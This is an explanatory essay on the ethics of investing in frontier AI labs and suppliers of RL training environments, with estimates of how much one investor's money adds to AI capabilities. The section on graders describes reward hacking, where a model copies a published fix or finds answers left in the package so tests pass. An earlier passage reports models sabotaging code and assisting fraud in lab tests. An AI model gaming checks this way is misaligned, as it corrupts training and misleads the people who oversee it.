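# The ethics of investing in AI labs and in the companies that supply them

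## What do AI labs and their suppliers do, and how does an investor's money reach them?

Some people who think advanced AI could do great harm still accept owning part of a company that builds it. Must they then also accept owning part of a supplier that depends on that company's orders?

A *frontier lab* is a company that trains the most capable general AI models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best known. Their *suppliers* are firms that earn much or all of their revenue by selling labs what they need to build models: chips, computing, data, testing, and simulated workplaces where a model can practise. People who worry about AI have already quarrelled over one supplier, Mechanize, a startup that sells software engineering tasks for models to practise on.

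### What a lab spends money on

AI labs spend most of their money on computing, mainly to develop new models rather than to run current ones. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent $7.33 billion on compute (chips, data centres and the power to run them) and related infrastructure in 2025, out of $12.65 billion in operating expenses, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026). In the first half of 2026 it spent $8.95 billion on compute. Running Claude for paying customers accounted for $2.38 billion of that, while training, research and the company's own use of its models accounted for at least $5.93 billion, by the estimate in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026).

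This is why investing in a lab raises a moral question that investing in a bakery does not. If AI models' *capabilities*, meaning what they can do, grow faster than anyone's ability to understand and control the models, a serious accident or loss of control becomes more likely. Anthropic's researchers have watched models sabotage code, assist fraud and manipulate information in controlled tests. In September 2026 the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the whole industry to slow down. He wrote that with an extra year or two spent on alignment, the work of making models reliably do what people intend, "we could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong" (quoted in Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). Anthropic released a new model, Opus 5.5, later the same month.

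For anyone who shares Amodei's worry, money that speeds up the next model uses up time that safety research needs.

### How a training environment works

A *training environment* is a simulated task or workplace in which a model practises and an automatic grader rewards success. The industry calls it an RL environment, after reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and reward. Barber and Denain, writing for the research organisation Epoch AI, give the fullest account of the business, based on answers from 18 people at labs and environment startups. One of their examples is a code repository, which contains the files of a software project and a record of every past change.

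The seller picks a point in the project's history just before its programmers fixed a bug, when one or more of the project's automatic tests still fail. It packages the code from that point with an operating system and programming tools, and writes an instruction to fix the bug. The model reads and edits files and runs commands. When it finishes, the grader runs the tests. If the failing tests now pass, and the ones that passed before still do, the attempt earns the reward. The lab has the model try the same task many times, compares the attempts, and adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make it more likely to repeat what it did in the successful attempts.

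A model learns only from differences between its attempts at a task, so it learns nothing if every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds. Several of the people Barber and Denain interviewed therefore wanted tasks that the current model solves at least 2 or 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 tries, and one of them might discard a task once the success rate reached about 70%. Tasks therefore stop being useful as models improve. Jerry Wu, who runs the environment seller Halluminate, told Inc. Russia that environments have to double in difficulty roughly every six to eight months to keep improving the best models.

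Raw material is plentiful, but only a small share of it becomes usable tasks. Kourabi and Patel (2026) explain in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that SWE-rebench, a public collection of coding tasks, started from about 450,000 proposed changes in 30,000 repositories and ended with 21,336 tasks, under 5% of the total. Most candidates did not meet simple requirements, such as having a test that failed before the fix and passed after it.

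The grader is harder to get right. It checks whether the tests pass, but they can pass without the bug being fixed. A model may search for the published fix and copy it, or find the answer in a later version of the project if the seller left one in the package. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, and it is harmful because training then reinforces the cheating. The people Barber and Denain spoke to consistently ranked resistance to reward hacking above every other mark of quality, and one founder said that achieving it takes "many many iterations". A bad task also wastes compute. Mechanize estimates that a lab spends about $2,400 on compute for each task in training, which is more than most tasks cost to buy.

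Code was an early subject for AI training environments because tests make it easy to grade, but sellers now imitate much of office life. They build working copies of Excel, Slack and the terminals that financial analysts use. Turing, a data company, has invented a pillow manufacturer called Cirrus Sleep, with financial records, performance reviews and office gossip, according to WOWO's *AI Companies Are Creating Fictional Workplaces*, which relays a report in The Atlantic.

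Barber and Denain heard prices of $200 to $2,000 for a typical task and about $300,000 for a faithful copy of a complicated product such as Slack, with contracts often worth six or seven figures a quarter. A simple replica of a website costs about $20,000. Labs pay four to five times as much for an exclusive environment as for one that rivals can also buy. At some labs, individual teams or researchers make their own deals, while OpenAI uses a central data team, as The Information has reported. Labs also build environments themselves, partly to avoid the seller's margin and partly to keep their training priorities secret.

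### Who the suppliers are, and how much they need the labs

Chip and cloud companies have by far the largest contracts. Tom's Hardware added up the deals named in Anthropic's filing and got a total of $782–807 billion between 2026 and 2036. That includes about $161 billion in rent to Broadcom for equipment built around Google's chips, at least $114.5 billion to Google itself and at least $110 billion to Amazon. But Google, Amazon and Microsoft had enormous businesses before these deals and would still have them if a lab stopped ordering. Smaller cloud firms have less other business to rely on. Nscale has a contract with Anthropic worth up to $44.6 billion, and Lambda has one worth about $41.3 billion.

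Human-data firms such as Surge, Mercor and Handshake hire doctors, lawyers, bankers and programmers to write tasks, model answers and marking schemes. Surge reported $1.2 billion in revenue for 2024, according to *AI labs invest in RL environments for autonomous agents* (Çelebi, 2025). Kourabi and Patel believe that most of these firms' revenue comes from a few Western labs. This dependence hurt Scale AI, once among the largest of these firms. After Meta absorbed most of the company, several other labs largely stopped buying from it because they did not want Meta to learn what data they were after.

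Specialist environment sellers depend on labs most of all. Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 of these sellers in January 2026, nearly all with fewer than 20 employees and between one and three customers. Halluminate, which builds financial tasks, had nine employees when it raised $30 million in October (Shao, 2026, *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million*). Its paying customers are four of the five big American closed-model labs, and it has chosen not to sell to ordinary businesses. The line between environment sellers and human-data companies is fading, though. Scale AI said in February 2026 that almost half of its new training-data projects involved environments, and in July Mercor bought the environment maker Deeptune (Riley, 2026, *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*).

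Other firms test models for faults and dangerous abilities, or protect them from theft. Their dependence on labs is the hardest to gauge, since a security company may also serve banks and governments. Testing also overlaps with training, because an environment that can train a model can also measure one. A startup employee told Barber and Denain that requests for training outnumber requests for measurement by perhaps ten or twenty to one. Sellers often do not know which use a customer has made of their work, so an investor in a "testing" company may own part of a training company without realising it.

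### How big the environment market is

In September 2025 The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. That figure is often repeated, but Anthropic may not have budgeted that much. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* put Anthropic's spending on outside sellers of coding and computer-use environments at tens of millions of dollars a year, likely to grow three to five times into 2026. Even if "tens of millions" meant $90 million, fivefold growth would give $450 million. Wing VC invests in the field and has reason to talk the market up, which makes its lower estimate more believable. But the two estimates cover slightly different purchases, so both could be right.

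Later figures come from individual sellers. Halluminate's annualized revenue was more than $50 million by October 2026. AfterQuery, founded in January 2025, passed $100 million in annualized revenue, according to Chowdhry in *AfterQuery*, but it sells datasets as well as environments. Since there are dozens of sellers and several large data firms, total environment sales of some hundreds of millions of dollars a year are easy to believe, and more than a billion is quite possible. In March, Fortune (2026) reported a forecast that the "reinforcement learning market" would grow from $11.6 billion in 2025 to over $90 billion by 2034, but that market includes tools and much else, so the forecast is little help in estimating environment sales.

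Even $1 billion for environments is modest next to what Anthropic spends on computing. Its spending on compute for training, research and internal use ran at about $12 billion a year in early 2026, so the environments would have added roughly 8% to that. But Barber and Denain call making good tasks a key bottleneck, and without such tasks much of the $12 billion could be wasted.

### Four routes from an investor to a lab

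Anthropic listed its shares on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, and the sale illustrates nearly every way to invest in a lab.

A *primary investment* buys newly issued shares, and the money goes to the company. In Anthropic's initial public offering, the company and some existing shareholders sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, for about $93.5 billion. About $91.6 billion of that went to the company (Anthropic, 2026). A company does not always spend the money it raises. The blogger thezvi remarks in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that at the end of June, months before the offering, Anthropic still held about $131.7 billion of the $141.1 billion it had raised since its founding.

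A *secondary purchase* buys existing shares from another holder, and the company receives nothing directly. About 23.6 million of the shares in the offering belonged to Anthropic's co-founders, who collected the remaining $2 billion or so, so a purchase in the offering was 98% primary. When trading opened the next morning at $111.50, anyone who bought at that price paid all of it to the previous owner. Such a purchase may still help the company by supporting the price at which it can issue shares later, depending on how share prices respond to demand.

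*Pooled vehicles* put a manager between the investor and the shares. A typical one is a special purpose vehicle, a company that exists to hold a single investment. Its members contribute money and own a claim on the proceeds, while the vehicle owns the shares and its manager casts any votes they carry. Mascarenhas and Lipschultz report in *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut* that some holders of older Anthropic stakes were marketing them through such vehicles around the time of the listing. An investor has to ask whether a vehicle is buying an existing stake, in which case the cash goes to the previous holder, or new shares in a funding round, in which case it goes to the lab. Losing the vote may matter little at Anthropic, because a single share held by the founders' company carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1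 Registration Statement* (2026). OpenAI does not plan to list before 2027, and its shares will trade only in private deals until it lists.

People who invest through an *index fund* may own shares in AI companies without having thought about AI. An index fund buys every company on a published list, roughly in proportion to size. Anthropic joins the Nasdaq-100 list on December 21, 2026. Investment products with more than $800 billion in assets follow that list, and a JPMorgan analyst expects them to buy over $12 billion of Anthropic stock, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Eyes $12 Billion In Passive Buying On Nasdaq-100 Spot* (2026). The funds buy from existing holders, so these are secondary purchases too. Savers in the same funds have for years owned shares in Nvidia, Microsoft and Google's parent company, which make up a good part of the labs' supply chain.

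### How money reaches a supplier

The largest AI labs and their suppliers are hard to invest in separately. Alongside its public offering, Anthropic sold about $26 billion of non-voting shares to AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and the chip manufacturer TSMC, so anyone who owns Nvidia shares now indirectly owns a small part of Anthropic. The buyers all make chips or rent out computing, so some of the money they invested will come back to them as payment for orders. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) notes the unease in financial markets about such circular deals, which make it hard to tell how much of the industry's growth is the same money passing between companies.

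With a small supplier, by contrast, the lab pays the firm for work, and none of the investor's money flows to the lab. The investor's money lets the firm hire more engineers and experts and have more tasks ready for sale, perhaps at a lower price. Kourabi and Patel suspect that Anthropic encourages many sellers to compete for this reason, since competition pushes prices down and draws in investors who "further subsidize costs". When Bespoke Labs, another environment seller, raised $40 million in July 2026, its backers included Wing VC and insiders from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, according to *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents* (Dina, 2026). The labs will not receive any of that $40 million as income, but they may benefit from some of it through environments that arrive sooner or cost less.

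## How much does one investor's decision change what a company can spend?

Investors almost always buy listed shares from other shareholders (a secondary purchase), so buying one can change what the company spends only through the share price. In a private funding round the money goes to the company, but another investor might have supplied it instead. In both cases, the relevant measure is *additional capital*, the money the company would have lacked without that one investor's decision.

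### Selling listed shares

When ethical investors sell a company's shares, the price has to fall a little to attract other buyers. At a lower share price, the company must sell a larger stake to raise the same sum. This means its *cost of capital*, the return it must offer investors, has risen. Some projects that were worth doing at the old cost no longer are, so the company grows more slowly.

Two finance professors, Berk and van Binsbergen (2023), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, accept this reasoning but calculate that the effect is tiny. In their model some investors refuse to hold "dirty" shares, so everyone else has to hold more of them than they would like, and wants a higher return for carrying a lopsided portfolio. The formula is:

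change in cost of capital ≈ market risk premium × (refusers' wealth ÷ everyone else's wealth) × dirty companies' share of the market × (1 − correlation²)

The market risk premium is the extra return that investors expect from shares over safe assets. The correlation measures how closely dirty and clean shares move together. If they moved in perfect step the last term would be zero, because a portfolio full of dirty shares would be no riskier than a balanced one and nobody would need much persuading to hold it. (Strictly, the formula gives the change in the gap between dirty and clean companies' costs, which slightly overstates the rise for the dirty ones.)

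Berk and van Binsbergen put the risk premium at 6%. They assume that refusers own 2% of wealth, the share of mutual fund money in socially conscious funds, and that dirty companies make up 27% of the market. The correlation, measured over five years, was 0.93. So the change is 6% × (2 ÷ 98) × 27% × (1 − 0.93²), or about 0.0045%. They report it as 0.44 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). A company that had to offer investors 10% would have to offer about 10.0045%.

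Industry groups that promote ethical investing claim that as much as 33% of wealth is invested this way. Even that share would raise dirty companies' cost of capital by only 10.6 basis points (0.106 percentage points). Berk and van Binsbergen note in a later summary that investors who refuse to hold these companies would have to own more than 80% of the market to raise that cost by a full percentage point.

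They also looked for the effect in actual prices. The FTSE USA 4Good index lists American companies that meet certain social and environmental standards, and the largest social index fund follows it. If ethical buying moved prices much, a company's shares should rise when it joined the index and fall when it left. In data from 2002 to 2021, share prices rose by an average of 0.24% when companies joined, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Dividing a price change by a share's duration (roughly, the average number of years an investor waits for its payoffs) gives the change in the cost of capital. With a duration of 25 years, a 0.24% price rise lowers the cost of capital by about one basis point. But the fund held only about $12 billion in a $50 trillion market in 2021, so the test can't show what much more ethical investment would do.

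### The same formula for AI shares

AI companies make up a large part of the stock market, and other shares are a poorer substitute for them than one diversified portfolio is for another. Both facts increase the estimated effect of one investor's decision. The AI rows below assume that these companies make up 40% of the market and have a correlation of 0.7 with the rest. These assumptions are meant to favor the view that selling matters.

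| Case | Wealth that refuses the shares | Share of market | Correlation | Rise in cost of capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berk and van Binsbergen, main case | 2% | 27% | 0.93 | 0.4 basis points |
| AI shares, few refusers | 0.1% | 40% | 0.7 | 0.1 basis points |
| AI shares, same refusers as the main case | 2% | 40% | 0.7 | 2.5 basis points |
| The same, with AI shares 1.5 times as volatile as the market | 2% | 40% | 0.7 | 5.6 basis points |
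| AI shares, many refusers | 10% | 40% | 0.7 | 14 basis points |

The volatility row uses the full version of the formula, which multiplies the result by the square of the dirty shares' volatility relative to the market's. Berk and van Binsbergen could leave that factor out because their two groups were about equally volatile.

So the answer for AI may be six or even twelve times theirs, but that is still only a few hundredths of a percentage point. Under the AI assumptions without the extra volatility, investors holding about 45% of wealth would have to refuse to invest to cause a one-point rise. That is less than 80%, but still far more than people worried about AI could organise.

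Percentages this small can be misleading because they apply to companies worth trillions of dollars. Suppose one investor sells $1 million of AI shares and buys shares in other industries. With the same inputs for AI, AI companies together must offer investors about $12,000 more in returns each year (6% × 40% × 0.51 × $1 million). At a duration of 25 years, their combined market value falls by about $300,000. This reduces a company's cash only when it issues new shares. If the companies issue new shares worth 2% of their value each year, together they raise about $6,000 less per year for as long as the effect lasts.

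### If prices respond strongly to money

Other research suggests that share prices move much more than this. *In Search of the Origins of Financial Fluctuations* (Gabaix and Koijen, 2021) estimates that when investors move $1 from bonds into shares, the value of the whole stock market rises by about $5, with a range of $3 to $8. Most standard models predict an effect about a hundred times smaller. Gabaix and Koijen call their view the *inelastic markets hypothesis*.

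Gabaix and Koijen attribute this to how few investors are free to sell when prices rise. A fund that must keep 80% of its assets in shares can't cash out just because shares have become a bit expensive. When prices rise, its whole portfolio is worth more, so the amount it wants to hold in shares rises too. Hedge funds have more freedom, but they hold less than 5% of the market. To measure the effect, Gabaix and Koijen isolated changes in large institutions' demand for shares that the economy as a whole didn't explain, and compared them with the price changes that followed. Those price changes seemed to last a long time.

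The $5 figure applies to money moving between bonds and shares in general. It doesn't cover someone who sells Nvidia shares to buy shares in a supermarket chain, because the total invested in shares stays the same. Gabaix and Koijen cite estimates that imply each extra $1 of demand for a single company's shares raises its market value by roughly $1. For broad groups of shares, such as those of small companies, the evidence they cite implies a rise closer to $5. AI shares tend to rise and fall together, so they may behave more like a group.

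If that is right, selling $1 million of AI shares lowers the companies' value by $1 million to $5 million, rather than $300,000, and they lose $20,000 to $100,000 a year in cash on new shares, rather than $6,000. If investors with 2% of wealth refused to hold AI shares, prices would fall by 2 to 10%. At a 25-year duration, that would raise the companies' cost of capital by 8 to 40 basis points. A rise of 40 basis points might be large enough for a company to consider when deciding whether to build a data centre.

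The top of that range may be too high. *This piece is proving to have legs* (2021), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, raises the concern that the hypothesis implies excess returns. If ethical selling left AI shares 10% too cheap, investors without such scruples could profit by buying them, and some would. The index test also found hardly any response, although it involved small sums.

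Anthropic's first day of trading roughly illustrates how investors' money can move prices. Its shares closed 17% above the offer price while the Nasdaq Composite fell by more than 2%, with Apple, Microsoft, Nvidia and Google all down. The economist Mohamed El-Erian thought that investors had sold other holdings to make room, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Closes Up 17% While Nasdaq Falls*. If so, some of the money that went into Anthropic came out of other AI companies, which would reduce the net effect on the industry. One day is weak evidence, though, and technology shares had already been falling for weeks.

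### A $500 estimate for Microsoft

A commenter in the LessWrong forum thread *Ethical AI investments?* reckoned that selling $300,000 of Microsoft stock might cut the company's AI spending by about $500. Someone in the thread had sold shares in Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta after watching an alarming interview about AI.

Buying $1,000 of Microsoft shares can make Microsoft at most $1,000 better off. If the benefit were larger, Microsoft would gain by buying its own shares, and would keep buying until the advantage disappeared. Another commenter argued more simply that the most a buyer can do for Microsoft is to buy new shares directly from it, in which case Microsoft gets exactly what the buyer pays.

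To get from the bound to an estimate, the first commenter looked at how a lower share price might hurt Microsoft. The company would get less for any shares it issued or used to pay staff. But it was buying back more shares than it issued, so a lower price could save it money, and the commenter counted this effect as zero. The remaining effect was on borrowing. If a fall from $300 to $100 a share raised Microsoft's interest rate from 2% to 4%, then a fall of one cent would cost it about $60,000 a year on $60 billion of debt. If the sale lowered the price by one cent for one month, Microsoft would lose $5,000. If a tenth of its spending went on AI, that spending would fall by $500.

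Nearly every number here is a guess, as the commenter admitted, but some of the errors offset each other. Microsoft had about 7.4 billion shares, so one cent a share is $74 million of market value, which is far too large a response to a $300,000 sale, even by Gabaix and Koijen's standards. But they would expect the effect to last much longer than one month. If the sale instead took $300,000 off Microsoft's value for ten years, the same borrowing calculation would give a loss of about $2,400, roughly half the original $5,000.

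The last step is weaker because, as a reply in the thread pointed out, a company that spends a tenth of its budget on AI may still put most of an *extra* dollar there. Accounting for this alone could raise the $500 figure to several thousand dollars.

The buyback step now looks weaker, at least for Microsoft's rivals. In June 2026 Google's parent, Alphabet, announced an $80 billion sale of new stock, largely to expand its AI infrastructure, and raised the figure to $84.75 billion two days later, according to PYMNTS's *Alphabet Increases Record-Breaking Stock Offering to Feed AI Demand* (2026). The Tech Portal's *Google's parent Alphabet confirms $80Bn equity raise plan for AI expansion* (2026) reports that it was also relying less on buybacks. Alphabet planned to sell up to $40 billion of the shares gradually at market prices, with about $30 billion of the proceeds going to taxes on staff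 share awards, according to Verdict's *Alphabet plans $80bn equity raise as Berkshire invests $10bn* (2026). A company that is selling stock this way raises more money when its share price is higher.

The upper bound is more reliable than the estimate, but it applies to the benefit to Microsoft rather than to AI spending. Lenders will often lend more to a company with more equity, so a dollar of new equity can support more than a dollar of spending.

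### What $1 million adds in a private round

The formula for listed shares doesn't apply to a private round, where the company sells its own shares at a negotiated price to a limited number of investors. There, an investor's effect depends mostly on *replaceability*, the degree to which someone else would have supplied the same money. The dollar figures below are rough judgements and are less reliable than the reasons behind them.

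A company can fall short of its fundraising target in an *early round*. Suppose a new lab wants $20 million and most of the investors it knows have already declined. If an investor offering $1 million drops out, there might be an even chance that nobody replaces the money, so the investment adds about $500,000 on average. It could add more than $1 million if the investor is respected enough to attract others. But a startup founded by famous researchers may have investors waiting from its first week, and then $100,000 is a more sensible guess for the same $1 million. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, has said that the company would have found funding without him.

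Berk and van Binsbergen draw a similar distinction. They expect funding projects that look unprofitable to have a large effect, since nobody else would pay for them. Refusing to fund profitable projects should change little, because plenty of other investors would fund them. By this test, investing in a lab before most investors believe in it has a far larger effect than investing later.

In an *oversubscribed late round*, investors ask for more shares than the company wants to sell, so many get less than they asked for. If one withdraws, another takes the shares, and the company loses money only if the withdrawal lowers the price. Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion days before it filed draft listing papers in June 2026, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic confidentially files for IPO*. It therefore sold about 6.7% of the company. If an extra $1 million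 of demand would have raised the valuation by $1 million, Anthropic would have collected 6.7% of that, or $67,000. The true figure for an oversubscribed round is probably lower, since the company and its lead investors often settle the price before smaller investors commit.

Not every late funding round attracts more money than the company wants. In September 2026 OpenAI hoped to raise at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI targets US$30 billion in funding at US$1.4 trillion value* (2026). By late October it had lowered the valuation to $1.25 trillion, and by mid-November it had reportedly raised $15 billion, half of what it first sought (Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Reportedly Raises $15B At $1.25 Trillion Valuation*, citing CNBC). Bloomberg reported $11 billion so far and perhaps $20 billion by the close, according to Mesazhi's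 *OpenAI arrin vlerësimin marramendës prej 1.25 trilion dollarësh*.

Another $1 million in that round might have been almost entirely additional, at least for a while. But people close to the deal called it an "opportunistic" bridge to a stock market listing (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead*). If OpenAI lists in 2027 and raises the missing money then, an investor in this round will mainly have provided the money some months earlier. Even this disappointing round valued the company 47% higher than its March round, which raised $122 billion.

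An *employee share sale* is a secondary purchase too, but it can still help a lab, because people accept shares as pay more readily if they can sell them, and a high price makes the next funding round look cheap by comparison. If a later round sells 6 or 7% of the company and the price effect carries over in full, $1 million of buying lets the lab raise an extra $60,000 to $70,000. That is unlikely, because investors in the next round will give more weight to the lab's revenue and latest model than to what employees got for their shares, so a few thousand dollars seems more likely.

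### What $1 million adds in a public offering

Anthropic's public offering was more oversubscribed than most private rounds. Two days before trading began, bankers were telling investors that orders came to nearly seven times the shares on sale, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic approaches final IPO hurdle after tech stocks churn*. The company set aside up to 20% of the shares for ordinary savers (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*). Because orders so far exceeded supply, even a small investor in the offering was probably taking shares that somebody else wanted.

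Total demand still made a large difference to how much Anthropic raised. The company first planned to sell about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78, according to RTTNews' *Anthropic Sets IPO Price Range At $70-$78 Per Share* (2026), which would have raised about $62.5 billion at the top of that range. It sold 956 million at $83, for about $79.4 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. (Neither total includes the extra shares its bankers had an option to buy.) Many investors each contributed a little to the difference of about $17 billion.

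The offering valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, so the new shares were about 5% of the company. If $1 million of extra demand raised the company's value by $1 million, Anthropic received an extra $50,000 for those shares. With Gabaix and Koijen's larger multiplier of five, it received an extra $250,000. But bankers don't recalculate the price for every order, and they had evidently left some demand unmet, because trading opened higher, at $111.50. The most defensible estimate for one buyer of $1 million in shares is between zero and $50,000.

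Anthropic's shares fell below their $83 offer price on November 24, three trading days after closing at $97.17 (Dina (2026), in *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time*), a drop of more than 14%. By comparison, if investors with 2% of wealth refused to hold AI shares, the 2.5 basis points in the table would lower the prices of those shares by about 0.6%. An ordinary bad week for AI stocks hurts a lab's ability to sell new shares far more than ethical investors are likely to, though each remaining buyer is harder to replace when investors are nervous.

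### Does the lab spend the extra money?

Extra capital changes what a lab does only if the lab would otherwise have run short. Anthropic had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September 2026. Its IPO raised about $79.4 billion, excluding the bankers' option to buy more shares, and a private sale to chip and cloud companies raised another $26 billion, bringing the total to about $237 billion. Its operations nearly broke even in the third quarter, losing $567 million on revenue of $16.96 billion, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* (2026). An extra $50,000 would not change what the company could spend on next month's training run.

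An investor's decision might matter later. RTTNews reports that Anthropic has committed to spend about $901 billion on computing and infrastructure, with $452 billion due before the end of 2030. That is more than $100 billion a year, while its revenue was running at an annual rate of $81 billion at the end of October. If sales keep growing fast, the company can cover these bills without much new money from investors. If growth stalls, how much computing it can still afford will depend on the cash it raised in 2026, and an investor who added to that cash will have helped to keep development going through a slump.

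Other companies in the industry may run short of money sooner. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that some of its computing providers depend on outside financing to buy chips and build capacity, and that if this financing becomes unavailable or more expensive, the computing Anthropic has ordered may arrive late or not at all.

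## How much does money put into a supplier add to AI capabilities?

A seller of training environments that raises $1 million does not make AI models $1 million better. Other investors might have supplied some of the money, and other people might have built some of the tasks. The effect is the product of four numbers:

capability gained = additional capital × output per dollar × (1 − share others would have made) × capability per dollar of output

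Output here means the environments and tasks the seller makes with the extra money. The "others" are rival sellers and the lab's own staff.

### A worked example

Every number in this example is an assumption. An investor puts $1 million into an environment seller that could have raised $800,000 of it elsewhere, so $200,000 is additional. The seller uses that $200,000 to make $200,000 worth of tasks. Others would have made 70% of those tasks anyway, so the investment adds $60,000 worth.

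A second investor puts $1 million into an oversubscribed funding round at a lab. The lab would have raised 98% of that anyway, so the investment adds only $20,000. The lab spends 60% of the added money, or $12,000, on research and training. If a dollar of tasks and a dollar of lab research improve models equally, the supplier investment adds five times as much to capabilities.

| Change to the example | $1 million in the supplier | $1 million in the lab |
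|---|---|---|
| None | $60,000 | $12,000 |
| Only 3% of the supplier's money is additional | $9,000 | $12,000 |
| Others would have made 95% of the tasks | $10,000 | $12,000 |
| 10% of the supplier's money and 5% of the lab's is additional, and others would have made 85% of the tasks | $15,000 | $30,000 |
| The lab is struggling to find investors, so 50% of its money is additional | $60,000 | $300,000 |

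If only one number changes, the ranking reverses when less than 4% of the supplier's money is additional, when others would have made more than 94% of the tasks, or when more than 10% of the lab's money is additional. Changing the lab's research share can't reverse the ranking, because even at 100% the lab figure is only $20,000.

The result depends most on what share of the money the lab could not have raised elsewhere. That share has the widest plausible range of any number in the example, from close to zero in a popular offering to half or more in a round that falls short of its target.

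The example also ignores that the lab has to pay for the tasks. A lab with plenty of cash can buy them without cutting anything else, so it gains their full value, while an extra $20,000 of capital wouldn't change what it does. A lab short of cash has to take the price out of its computing budget, so it gains only the tasks' value minus their price, while $20,000 of new capital pays for work it would have dropped. Compared with investing in a lab, investing in a supplier therefore seems to add more to capabilities when labs have plenty of cash, as Anthropic does now, and less in a slump.

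Both effects are tiny next to what labs spend. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI will spend about $19 billion on research computing in 2026, and Anthropic was spending on it at a rate of about $12 billion a year. If 1% more spending at these two labs makes progress 0.5% faster, $12,000 brings a year's progress forward by about six seconds, and $60,000 by about 30 seconds. A $100 million stake in the supplier, on the same terms, would bring it forward by 50 minutes.

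### Would the supplier have found the money elsewhere?

Successful sellers need little outside money. Butcher (2026) reports in *This startup pivoted from EdTech into AI, and just hit $100M ARR* that OOAK, a French company that sells real-world training data to labs, reached $100 million in annualized revenue on $3.7 million of seed funding. Halluminate had raised only $8.5 million before its $30 million round in October, and its chief executive told Inc. Russia that it was already profitable. Labs also help new sellers get started. Kourabi and Patel report that Anthropic is often a new company's first customer and sometimes advises it on how to build environments.

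Investors also compete for the better companies. Brendan Foody, who runs Mercor, put his own money into Deeptune's $43 million round three months before Mercor bought the company. He told Fortune (2026) that a future acquisition had been his main reason for investing. For companies like these, 20% looks too high, and 5% may be closer.

A first cheque to unknown founders can matter far more. OOAK's annual revenue is 27 times its seed money, so if one seed investor had been indispensable, each dollar invested would have led to much more than a dollar of output. But OOAK is a rare success, and without it the labs would probably have bought most of the data it sold them from someone else.

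Suppliers can't turn money directly into good tasks, either. One founder told Barber and Denain that the only thing limiting the company's revenue was the difficulty of making more tasks of the quality that labs require. Experts are fairly easy to find, but managing them and checking their work is hard.

### How much would others have made anyway?

New sellers appear quickly. Arcfront, which launched publicly in November 2026, says that four of the five leading labs became customers in less than a year and that it has built more than 1,000 environments, according to CIOL's *Scaler Cofounder Anshuman Singh Launches AI Startup Arcfront*. Arcfront has not named the labs. If the claim is roughly right, a newcomer can replace a missing seller within months. The blogger andersonbcdefg, who advises readers against starting an environment company, expects unemployed programmers with AI coding tools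 to crowd into the business. Sellers also compete with free environments, because a paid one has to be better than anything a lab can download.

Labs are also doing more of the work themselves. A founder told Barber and Denain that there had recently been "substantially more in-housing". OpenAI is building its own human-data team, according to Kourabi and Patel, and Google already owns the kind of products that outside sellers have to imitate, such as Docs and Sheets. Much of the work of creating coding tasks can be automated. The Chinese lab DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks extracted from the code-sharing site GitHub, and a method called SWE-smith uses a language model to add bugs to working software.

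For ordinary coding tasks and website copies, 70% looks low, and 85 or 90% seems more likely. The figure is probably below 100%, because labs keep paying outsiders even though it costs more.

Kourabi and Patel found that most environment sellers work under exclusive contracts, so each task helps only one lab. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* points out that a seller without such a contract can supply the same task to another lab at almost no cost. The seller also has reason to do so before models outgrow the task. If five labs train on it, the $60,000 in the example could be worth up to five times as much. Some of the benefit may go to labs the investor would rather not help. ChinaTalk estimates that American data companies sell roughly half a billion dollars' worth of data to Chinese labs. Even under an exclusive contract, a seller can use what it learned on one job to build a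 similar environment for another customer.

### How much better do the tasks make the models?

Labs train a model in two main stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict an enormous body of text, and researchers track its *loss*, which falls as the predictions improve. *Post-training* follows, and includes reinforcement learning, in which the model practices in environments. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not depend on this later reinforcement learning. So if two models have the same loss but different abilities, something other than pretraining caused the difference.

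Kaplan's figures, reported in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, show how large that difference can be. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all had a loss of about 0.90 but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests of ability. GPT-4.5 predicted text better, with a loss of 0.876, but scored only 137.

The best models' scores on the original index have risen by 14 points a year since the first *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering, came out in September 2024. Other models' scores rose by 6 points a year, according to Epoch AI. If reinforcement learning explained the whole gap, it would account for 8 of the 14 points, or 57% of recent progress. But at about the same time, labs also began to let models use more computing power on each answer, and Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) could not separate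 the two causes. It found a speed-up in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to grade, but none on a set of unusual machine-learning problems.

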